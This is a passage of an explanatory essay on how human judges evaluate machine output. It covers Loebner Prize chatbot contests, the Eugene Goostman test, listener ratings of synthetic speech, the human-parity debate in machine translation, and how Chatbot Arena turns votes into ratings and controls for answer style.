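The confederate whom judges ranked as most human in 1994 thought that being irritable and openly rude had helped, and Hutchens took this as a reason to give HeX emotions. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reports that judges in the 1993 contest mistook two of the five humans for programs, and that one judge ranked Weintraub's winning program above both.

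Entrants learned faster than judges. They came back year after year and could read the transcripts, whereas most judges took part once and could not apply what they had learned about chatbots' tricks to later contests. The chatbot author Bruce Wilcox writes in *Winning the Loebner's* (2014) that a typical entrant had spent over five years on a character. Judges as a group could become more experienced only if the public learned more about chatbots or organisers chose experts.

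### What the rule changes did to scores

In 1995 the organisers dropped the fixed topics and let the judges ask trick questions or type gibberish. The judges that year also all worked in or around the computer industry, mostly as journalists. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than before, but because the three changes came together, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The ranking changed too, so the new conditions did not lower every program's score by the same amount. Whalen's program, which was well suited to a restricted topic, had won the year before, and now Weintraub's returned to first place.

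Later organisers changed other parts of the design. According to the confederate's account in Salon (1997), the 1996 contest had five judges, five programs and one human, and each judge ranked the six from most to least human. The 2000 contest had six programs and four humans. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) says that judges talked to each for about 15 minutes, ranked all ten, and rated them on "responsiveness" and "human quality". LA Weekly reported that in another year a program called Jim scored 11% on a measure called the Turing percentage scale.

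*2008 Loebner Prize* (2009), by Huma Shah, is the most useful record of the following years. Shah organised the 2008 contest with Warwick at the University of Reading. Together with the 1991 figures, the paper shows that the scores have little in common.

| Year | Conversation | Judgments per program | Best program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About 7 minutes, one agent at a time, fixed topic | 10 | 5 judges called it human |
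| 2003 | 5 minutes, one agent at a time | 9 | One judge rated it "probably a human" |
| 2004 | Over 20 minutes, program and human side by side | 4 | Highest score from any judge: 48 |
| 2006 | Over 20 minutes, side by side, typing visible letter by letter | 4 | Highest score from any judge: 28 |
| 2008 | 5 minutes, side by side, whole messages | 12 | 3 judges took it for the human |

Shah attributes the fall from 48 to 28, which looked as if programs were getting worse, to the move from short single conversations to long paired ones. This move should hurt programs, because a longer conversation gives the judge more chances to catch a repetition or contradiction, and a paired one provides a human for comparison. But the change came before the 2004 contest, so it can't explain a decline between 2004 and 2006. The letter-by-letter display introduced in 2006 might explain it, since it let judges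 watch how their partners typed. Chance could also explain it, because with four programs and four judges, the highest score is one judge's opinion of one conversation.

For 2008, Shah and Warwick kept the paired format but returned to five minutes, because they thought programs weren't ready for more than twenty. They also wanted judges closer to Turing's average interrogator. More than a hundred people aged 8 to 64, experts and non-experts, chose the finalists in a preliminary round. In the final, Elbot convinced three of the twelve judges, or 25%, and Eugene Goostman came second with one. One more judge would have put Elbot past the 30% mark in Turing's forecast.

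Twelve judges are too few to support much of a conclusion. If a program fools three of them, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 5% to 57%. Singling out the winner also exaggerates its ability. If six equally good programs each had a 10% chance of fooling any given judge, at least one of them would still fool three or more of the twelve judges about half the time.

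These results can show a trend only if some part of the contest stayed the same. A few programs returned. A.L.I.C.E., which picked its replies from a very long list of canned answers, won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, according to *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). But its author was free to improve it between contests, and by 2004 the format had changed. Of the judges who served from 2004 to 2007, only Warwick had judged before, and Shah considered him uniquely placed to say whether programs had improved. But his first contest, in 2001, used single conversations, and his second, in 2006, used paired ones. Even a judge whose standards stayed constant could not have separated the effect of better programs from that of a harder test. For the same reason, the falling scores are not evidence that judges became stricter.

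The later contests mostly kept the paired format, and fooling even one judge could still make the news. In 2010 Wilcox's program Suzette won and persuaded one judge to choose it over a human. Wilcox announced the result in *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* and remarked that perhaps the judge had "confused himself".

### Eugene Goostman

The most famous result came from outside the Loebner Prize, at a Turing test that Warwick, Shah and the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Thirty judges compared a hidden program with a hidden human in five-minute typed conversations on any topic they liked. Eugene Goostman, one of five programs, convinced ten judges (33%) that it was human, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

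Vladimir Veselov and colleagues had given Goostman the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy who spoke English as a second language, which explained his limited knowledge and poor grammar. He also made typing mistakes. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* argues that such deliberate mistakes hide a much larger gap in intelligence, because they make interrogators more willing to forgive the errors the program can't avoid. Like ELIZA's role of therapist, the character lowered the judge's acceptance threshold. Weintraub had found an excuse for nonsense and Whalen one for ignorance, but Goostman's character excused both ignorance and bad English, even when the judge could talk about anything. Researchers later used written instructions to give language models invented characters too.

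The organisers had a reasonable answer to some of their critics, stressing that they had not restricted the topics and that judges had compared each program directly with a human. Shah had already defended the five-minute limit after the 2008 contest by quoting Turing's phrase "five minutes of questioning". She noted that Turing never said the participants had to be native speakers of English. Turing had also expected the machine to use tricks. Shah rejected a suggestion that untrained people should not judge, arguing that everyone will have to live with intelligent machines.

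These points show that the test was a fair attempt to test Turing's forecast, but not that Goostman met the separate criterion for the imitation game. Even for the forecast, the margin was small, since Goostman deceived ten of the thirty judges and nine would have been exactly 30%.

Goostman fooled ten of the thirty judges, up from one of twelve in 2008, but the two results are hard to compare. Both tests used five-minute paired conversations and the same team ran them, but the developers had had six years to work on the program, and the judges and confederates were different. Even if every judge in both years had been equally easy to fool, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in ten.

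In 2008, Goostman fooled one judge, a journalist, who compared it with a non-native English speaker and took that person for the machine. Shah doesn't give the judge's reasons, but a program that gives an excuse for its bad English may have an advantage over a person who doesn't.

### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

After the first contest, Shieber thought it should not continue in that form. Shieber argued that a technology prize works when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond what people can already do. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight met both conditions. Henry Kremer established it in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977. In 1991, a program that could converse like a human was much further from being achieved.

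To show what happens when a prize comes too early, Shieber imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, starting in 1492. The first winner uses big springs on their shoes. Since nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, the best plan for the next contest is to build bigger springs. After 25 years, the organisers announce that flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same about conversational programs after the 1991 contest, comparing them with ELIZA.

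Shieber also objected to the fixed topics because they removed the openness that was the point of Turing's test without making the problem easier. Understanding ordinary talk about wine requires most of the same abilities as understanding ordinary talk about anything else. Similarly, restricting a calculator to even numbers would not make it easier to build. Shieber would have preferred a committee to give occasional awards for important discoveries, even those that brought no immediate advantage in a Turing test.

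Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that the main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself. Philosophers had discussed it for decades, but nobody had formally run one, though Colby's experiments with PARRY are at least a partial exception. Loebner also chose a yearly prize deliberately. Entrants knew that they had to beat only each other and not somebody's idea of a perfect program, so a weak winner would encourage others to enter. They could also work on long-term ideas because the contest would be held again. As for the springs, Loebner replied that research often proves useful in unexpected places. He gave the example of Mozart, who complained of a sore backside after a coach journey to Vienna and might have been spared it by an early craze for springs.

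The contest's history mostly supports Shieber's doubts about its value for AI. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women". In 1996 a month's work was enough to win, and in 2004 A.L.I.C.E. was still winning with canned answers. Loebner had a better case about the test itself, because the contests exposed problems that Turing's paper hardly touches, such as how to choose the hidden humans, whether judges should see the typing, and how to handle a person who seems too knowledgeable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the committee, expected the contest to teach people more about social psychology than about AI for a long time. Shieber doubted even that, because the contest wasn't designed as a controlled experiment.

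Relations between Loebner and the researchers got worse. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered $100 to anyone who could stop the contest. Loebner reasoned that the contest would end when someone won the grand prize and that Minsky would then owe the winner $100, so he declared Minsky a co-sponsor. Salon (2003) quotes a proposal for compulsory rounds, like the set figures in ice skating, to test programs on particular skills such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Only programs that did well would go on to the free conversation. This would have eliminated most of the hobbyists and their tricks, but the contest did not adopt it. The whole committee eventually resigned. Loebner (2001) recalled that he then required the grand prize winner to handle sound and images as well, which drew strong protests. Hutchens thought this put the $100,000 too far out of reach to remain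 a reason to enter.

In 2014 a British society for AI research took over the contest and held it at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker. That year four judges questioned four programs. Loebner died in 2016. For the last contest, in 2019, the organisers dropped the panel of judges and the hidden humans, and members of the public voted for the chatbot they liked best.

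## Ratings of synthetic speech, translation and generated text, 2013–2023

Programs that returned to the Loebner Prize had usually changed since their last appearance, so nobody could tell whether the judges' standards had changed too. Recordings of synthetic speech and saved machine translations stay the same, so researchers can give old outputs to new judges and check whether the ratings change.

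Ratings of the same samples may change because judges heard or read them alongside different samples, because standards shifted over the years, or because the judges were of a different kind, such as professional translators instead of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Between 2013 and 2023, researchers found strong evidence that the surrounding samples and the judges' expertise affect ratings, but much less evidence about whether standards changed over time.

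### Mean opinion scores and the voices of 2013

The usual measure of a synthetic voice is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it on its own, not against another recording, as excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. Researchers convert these labels to numbers from 5 down to 1 and average them. Engineers test telephone equipment the same way, usually with 20 to 100 listeners, according to *listening experiments*, an explanation from the US government agency NTIA.

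The Blizzard Challenge, a regular competition in which teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings, gave speech researchers a good opportunity to repeat an old test. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that the 2013 challenge received 15 entries, built from 300 hours of one American speaker reading audiobooks.

Nine years later, in *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) retested some of these voices, choosing the best 2013 system of each historical type. *TTSDS* (2024) lists the types as unit selection, which joins short pieces of recorded speech; a statistical method, which generates the sound from a model; and a hybrid of the two. Le Maguer and colleagues added four neural systems and asked listeners how natural all the voices sounded. The new systems scored higher than the old ones but lower than a human voice. The old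 systems scored one point lower than in 2013 on a five-point scale.

The three old systems stayed in the same order, but *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) points out that one pair that had differed significantly in 2013 no longer did. Range-frequency theory predicts that better voices will widen the range and so push the older voices' ratings closer together.

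The 2022 listeners were different people with nine more years of exposure to talking devices, but they also heard the old voices next to much better ones, so the lost point alone doesn't show that listeners had become more demanding since 2013. To isolate the effect of those years, researchers would have to play the old voices to new listeners without the neural systems.

Le Maguer and colleagues concluded that MOS is relative, although it began as an absolute rating, and that researchers should generally not report it as an absolute value. Their four follow-up experiments, which repeated and extended the 2013 test, support an explanation based on context. A system's score depended on whether the other systems were better or worse, according to ADAPT's *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* (2023), an announcement from the research centre where two of the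 three researchers worked.

### How listeners stretch the scale

Cooper and Yamagishi studied the effect of context more systematically. They examined range-equalizing bias, listeners' tendency to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the samples are. An earlier review of listening tests had compared the scale to a rubber ruler.

Cooper and Yamagishi started with recordings from 187 sources, mostly synthetic voices from more than a decade of research but also some human speakers. In the original test, each of 304 listeners had heard one sample from every source. Cooper and Yamagishi repeatedly kept the highest-rated half of the sources, creating tests with 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources. They recruited 200 new listeners, all native English speakers, and let each take part in only one test. Everyone rated about the same number of samples, so those in tests with fewer sources heard more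 from each one.

In the original test, nobody gave the lowest rating to any sample from the top 11 sources. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave the lowest rating many times. One voice from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge lost 1.28 points and came last. The competition was strong because five of the 11 sources were real people. The instructions, however, described every voice as computer-generated.

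Chance may explain part of that fall. Cooper and Yamagishi had selected the sources by their original scores, and a voice that had scored too high by chance would tend to score lower in any new test. They suspected this of the 2011 voice, which also did worst among the synthetic voices in the test with 23 sources. Still, it lost 0.89 points in that test and 1.28 in the smaller one. Both sets of ratings came from the same kind of listeners in one study, so years of experience can't explain the difference between the two losses.

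However, listeners only partly adjusted their ratings to the range of voices they heard. Those in the smaller tests still gave more high ratings than low ones, although they had never heard the worst voices. They seem to have judged each voice both against a lasting idea of good speech and against the other voices in the session.

Stretching can help researchers detect differences between sources. Among the 55 pairs of the top 11 sources, the original test found two significant differences, while the test with only those 11 found 25. The ranking also changed, and its correlation with the original was just 0.31. But the sources that swapped places were ones the original test couldn't separate, and both of its significant differences appeared again in the smaller test. The order of clearly unequal voices was therefore much more stable than their scores.

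Cooper and Yamagishi end by tracing the ratings of Tacotron 2, a neural speech system. Its developers reported a MOS of 4.53 in 2018, and other researchers reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these scores aren't comparable because the studies used different listeners, sentences, training data and versions of the system. They suggest that the scores may have fallen partly because each new study compared Tacotron 2 with better systems, unintentionally repeating their own experiment.

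Papers often omit the details needed to check such an explanation. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022 in *Stuck in the MOS pit* and found that most did not report the scale's labels or the instructions to listeners. Many did not make clear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality, and quality ratings tend to be higher.

### The claim of human parity in translation

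In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated individual sentences, which was then the accepted practice. Under this definition, a machine can reach parity either because it translates well or because the judges can't detect its errors.

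Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations and pick the better one or declare a tie. Some raters saw the Chinese source and judged adequacy, meaning how well the translation conveyed the original. Others saw only the English and judged fluency. Both groups judged isolated sentences and whole articles.

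When the professionals judged the adequacy of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine translation in 49.5% of cases and the human translation in 41.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation in 52% of cases and the machine translation in 37%, a statistically significant difference. Raters of fluency preferred the human translation for both sentences and articles.

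Some translation errors are visible only when a judge reads the whole article. In one article, the human translator called a Chinese app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, whereas the machine, which translated each sentence separately, gave it three names, including "Twitter Move Car". Any of these names might look acceptable alone. Professional skill alone had not been enough to reveal the difference in adequacy. The judges saw it because the task now gave them whole articles, not because their standards had changed.

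Judges' expertise affected the rankings in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations of the same sentences, with the neighbouring source sentences visible. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's, but the researchers did not. Five people are too few to represent two professions, but earlier work had also found crowd workers more tolerant of machine translation than professionals. The studies that supported using crowd workers as judges had tested older, weaker systems, whose mistakes were presumably easier to spot.

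The choice of texts also helped the machine. Half of the "Chinese" sentences in Microsoft's test were human translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. The human translation was significantly better on sentences first written in Chinese, while the machine was slightly, but not significantly, ahead on the others.

Läubli and colleagues then ordered a second human translation from an agency, which edited the English heavily for style and removed some of the content in the process. Professionals found no significant difference in adequacy between this translation and the machine's. Whether the machine translation achieved parity therefore depended on which human translation it was compared with, a problem the first Loebner committee had foreseen.

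### Crowd workers and professionals on the same translations

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) made a much larger comparison. It used translations from the 2020 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and collected new ratings from crowd workers and professional translators. Both groups used the same scale from 0 to 6 and could see the whole document.

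A separate group of professionals marked every error they found. Freitag and colleagues gave 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, so a lower total is better. These are some of the results for English to German.

| Translation | Crowd rating | Professional rating | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P (a deliberate paraphrase) | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
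| Tohoku, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Online-A, worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The professionals gave lower ratings than the crowd, by only 0.15 for the best human translation but by 1.16 for the best machine translation. In the threshold model, this looks more like a change in perceived quality than a higher threshold, because the professionals noticed errors in the machine translations that the crowd had missed. They also recognised the paraphrase as correct, whereas crowd workers seem to prefer literal translations that are easy to check.

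Raters' expertise can therefore change how they rank translations as well as how they score them. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation below all eight machine systems that Freitag and colleagues later re-examined, while the professionals ranked it above all eight. The procedures also differed, since WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference and did not see the Chinese. But when Freitag and colleagues showed crowd workers the source text and the document, those workers still ranked five of the eight systems above the human translation.

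Professionals didn't all apply the same standard either. Six of them marked errors in the Chinese–English translations, each with a similar workload and an equal share of every system's output. The strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient 3.50. If WMT replaced a lenient expert with a strict one between two years, every system's score would get worse, so Freitag and colleagues recommend having the same people rate all the systems being compared, where possible.

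### Untrained readers and GPT-3

To judge whether a machine wrote a text, readers need to know what machines can do, and in 2021 many didn't. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed crowd workers short stories, news articles and recipes. Half came from people and half from one of two language models, GPT-2 or its much larger successor GPT-3. Each of the 780 participants judged five texts of a little over 100 words.

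Participants identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3. The GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two thirds of the time. Separate groups judged the two models under the same conditions, so the drop is good evidence that GPT-3 wrote more convincingly, rather than of a change in the judges' standards.

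Clark and colleagues analysed a sample of the reasons people gave and found almost twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. People disagreed about whether grammatical errors were a sign of a human or a machine. One participant wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer", which was no longer true. Another read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, and thought a machine wouldn't understand such a character.

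Clark and colleagues then gave new groups of participants one of three kinds of brief training. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice on what to look for, 53% with three practice pairs of one human and one machine text, and 55% with three single practice texts whose answers were explained. Only the last was a significant improvement over no training. After this training, people commented on content twice as often and mentioned the supposed limits of machines less often. They also became more confident, giving "definitely" answers about 65% of the time instead of 50%, a larger increase than their accuracy justified.

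The results suggest that training affected both sensitivity and the criterion. With the practice texts, readers of stories were better at telling GPT-3 from human writing. The share of GPT-3 stories they recognised rose from 36% to 53%, while the share of human stories they wrongly suspected stayed near 40%. Readers of news mainly became warier. Their recognition of GPT-3 rose from 37% to 45%, but their false suspicion of human writers rose almost as much, from about 32% to 39%. The figures for human texts are calculated from the published totals. The contrast between stories and news is tentative, because accuracy did not improve significantly for any single type of text.

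The experiment shows that a few minutes of experience can change what judges look for, but not how the same people would have judged GPT-3 a year later, after reading more of its writing.

### Changes in evaluation practice

WMT adopted two of the reforms in 2019, using only texts originally written in the source language and letting raters see the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues report that an English–Czech system that had beaten a human translation under the 2018 rules took part again and lost significantly to a human translator. The texts and raters were also new, so the reversal can't be attributed to the rules alone, but the system's disadvantage was larger when raters scored whole documents than when they scored separate segments.

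Speech researchers have moved away from relying on MOS alone. ADAPT's announcement recommends MUSHRA for the time being. In this test, listeners rate several versions together with a reference recording and fixed anchor samples. The 2023 Blizzard Challenge used both methods. Its two baseline systems scored so low on MOS that the best entries' scores ended up close together, so the organisers gave the top three or four a separate MUSHRA test, according to *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023). But Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of good and bad samples, even though the anchors stayed the same.

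By 2025 some speech researchers were arguing that no single test suits every use of a synthetic voice. In their view, a voice made for language learners needs language learners as judges. Tests tailored in this way should give developers more useful results, but closer tailoring makes scores from different years harder to compare.

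## Chatbot Arena turns votes into rankings, 2023–2024

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to its website which of two answers they prefer. LMSYS, a research group with members from UC Berkeley and several other universities, opened the site in late April 2023. LMSYS's launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), appeared about a week later and ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. By then AI companies were citing the leaderboard as a standard measure of quality.

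Researchers who tested synthetic voices had found that listeners adjust how they use a rating scale to fit what they hear. Arena's founders faced a related problem. They could not give thousands of strangers the same grading standard, so they asked each visitor for a comparison rather than a rating.

### From prompt to vote

A vote on Arena, which the site calls a battle, goes like this:

1. The visitor writes a prompt on any subject and in any language.
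2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B.
3. The visitor votes, or keeps talking to both models until a winner emerges. In the early data the average conversation had only 1.3 turns.
4. The visitor picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers as bad.
5. The site reveals the models' names. The visitor can go on chatting, but LMSYS ignores any vote cast after this point.

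Hiding the models' names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote. A reply can still reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the model's name or maker, so LMSYS uses a keyword filter to remove those conversations.

Chatbot Arena favours pairs of models whose order is still uncertain, because another vote on a pair with a clear favourite adds little information. Chiang and colleagues give less weight to votes on pairs shown often, so that the choice of pairs doesn't distort the ratings.

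### From votes to ratings

Arena reports ratings on the scale that chess players know from the Elo system. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 20 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to about 53%, 100 points to 64%, and 400 points to 91%. On the first leaderboard, Vicuna-13B came top with a rating of 1169 and a model from Stability AI came last with 858, so the formula predicted that Vicuna would win about 86% of the votes between them.

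Small leads take many votes to establish. If one model truly leads another by 20 points, a researcher would need roughly 1,200 votes that picked a winner between them to show it.

The formula uses only the differences between models' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change its predictions. To set the scale, LMSYS gave Mixtral 8x7B a permanent rating of 1,114. If every model on the site improved equally, the ratings would stay the same.

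At first LMSYS updated the ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. If model A had an expected score of $E_A$ and an actual score of $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), its rating rose by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $K$ sets the size of the steps. This method gives recent games more influence, which makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline. It also makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial based on Arena's published code, gives an example in which reversing the order of the votes considerably changed the ratings.

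In December 2023 LMSYS announced that it had moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula but fits all the votes at once. It finds the ratings under which the recorded votes are most probable, and the order of the votes doesn't affect the result. Arena also computes a confidence interval for each rating. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

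The new method assumes that a model's strength never changes, so LMSYS began to rate dated versions of the same product separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap at which the older version should win 57% of the time. LMSYS considered three explanations for the older version's higher score. Voters might prefer it, the comparison might be unfair because it had left the site in the summer and never faced later models, or the voters and their prompts might have changed since then. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, where it could face the June version in front of the same voters, and after about 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. This early result counts against the idea that changed voters explained the whole gap.

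### Ties and rejected pairs

The Bradley–Terry formula handles only wins and losses, so LMSYS counts a tie as half a win for each model. Arena's code, as the tutorial reproduces it, puts "both are bad" votes in the same category as ties. A visitor who found both answers useless therefore has the same effect on the ratings as one who found both excellent. "Both are bad" is the only absolute judgment voters can give, and the leaderboard discards it. These votes are common, making up about 17% of the votes on unchanged models that Chen and colleagues studied.

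Counting rejections as half-wins also lets changes in the judges' standards affect the ratings. Suppose again that judges reject 16 of 100 pairs and the stronger model wins 56 of the other 84. With half a win for each rejection, it scores 64 out of 100, which gives it a lead of 100 rating points. If the judges become stricter and reject 24 pairs, and the stronger model still wins two thirds of the rest, its score falls to about 63 and its lead to 90 points, although nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. If LMSYS had dropped the rejected pairs, the lead would be 120 points in both cases. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a later analysis of Arena votes, drops rejected pairs but still counts ties as half-wins.

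Even an ordinary tie may be weak evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% of the battles were draws. How close two models' ratings were had almost no relation to how often they drew, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs. The prompt mattered more. Draws were 37% more likely when it was very easy and 35% more likely when it was highly objective, presumably because both models then gave the same correct answer. When Tang and colleagues left draws out of the rating updates, the ratings predicted later votes 1–3% better in relative terms, even though those votes still included draws.

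A statistician could instead treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares several such models with Arena's method on nearly 1.4 million votes. These models use more of what voters reported, but the ratings still couldn't show whether people found the answers acceptable unless ties were separated from votes rejecting both answers.

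### Live prompts instead of a fixed test

Most benchmarks of the time were fixed lists of questions with known answers. Such tests are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but a model may score well because it memorized questions that appeared in its training data. Many everyday requests, such as those for a poem or a travel plan, also have no single correct answer.

Arena was meant to avoid both problems by using new prompts and having a person decide which answer is better. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into about 600 topic clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the total. A developer therefore couldn't do well by preparing for a few kinds of question.

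These safeguards work against memorised answers, but developers can still learn what voters like and train a model to supply it. They can also privately test several versions before choosing one to release, a practice that caused a dispute in 2025.

The ratings also rest on strong assumptions, including that a single number can describe a model's strength. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 76% of the time. Real votes need not fit this pattern, since C may be good at whatever A does badly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the rule on Arena votes and reports that its failures are related to how similar two models' answers are.

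The method also assumes that models face comparable prompts. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to leads of almost 600 points and about 20 points on the rating scale. Thirty prompts per topic give only a rough estimate. Still, if Arena's visitors asked for more code and fewer film recommendations, GPT-4's lead would grow without any change in either model or in the voters' standards.

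Finally, the fit assumes that voters stay the same. The formula contains no date, so a vote from May 2023 counts as much as one from a year later. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and votes jumped whenever a new model or leaderboard appeared. The people who judged a model in its first week may have differed from those who judged it six months later.

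### How length and formatting won votes

By August 2024, people were asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Arena, and why the Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that the length and formatting of the models' responses partly explained these rankings.

LMSYS measured four features: an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. For each battle it then calculated the relative difference between the two answers on each feature, for example

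$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, but 40 tokens is twice as long as 20. LMSYS put these differences on a common scale, written $z$ below, and added them to the regression that produces the ratings:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

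Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and each $\gamma$ measures how much a feature helps to win votes. The regression in effect gives length a rating of its own, as if it were another contestant. What remains in $\beta$ is the model's strength against an opponent whose answers look the same. LMSYS calls this style control, and published these coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
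|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes between two otherwise equal models. That equals about 43 rating points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Lists seem to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

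Some ranks changed a good deal:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were tied for sixth place before style control, which moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to fourth and Grok-2-mini down to eighteenth. On a separate leaderboard for hard prompts, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh. The top model kept its place on both leaderboards, so style could not explain all of the original ranking.

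### Is a taste for style a bias?

Whether Arena should adjust its rankings for formatting depends partly on what they are supposed to measure. In slides for a 2024 conference, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". If satisfaction is the goal, then a clear layout is part of a good answer, and a ranking that removes its effect no longer reflects what people wanted. But someone who uses a model to write code that nobody will read has less reason to care about headers and bold type.

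A preference for long answers looks more like a mistake if voters would drop it after checking the content. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and experts to compare answers with deliberate flaws. They concluded that a single Elo score gives fluent style too much weight relative to factual accuracy, and proposed rating such qualities separately.

Style control measures an answer's length in tokens, so it treats padding and a thorough explanation alike. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning problem on which a model writes out its steps. Doing so makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right. The regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length and underrate the model. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was only observational and hoped to run randomised trials in which researchers would vary the style themselves.

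The coefficients also describe the average taste of all voters in the regression. If voters grew tired of padding, a correction based on old votes would penalise long-winded models for an advantage they no longer had. Researchers can reduce this problem by re-estimating the coefficients for each period. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a newer leaderboard that rates models in the same way, does so for each stage of its data collection.

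Style control became the default view of Arena's leaderboard in May 2025. Its operators, by then called LMArena, had noticed that recent models sounded more emotional than older ones. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they extended style control to count emojis and classify each answer's tone on five levels from very negative to very positive. The same difficulty returned, because a positive tone may go along with better answers, as LMArena noted. Developers can also move on to features the regression doesn't include yet, so the correction will tend to lag behind the models.

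### Do the crowd's votes match expert judgment?

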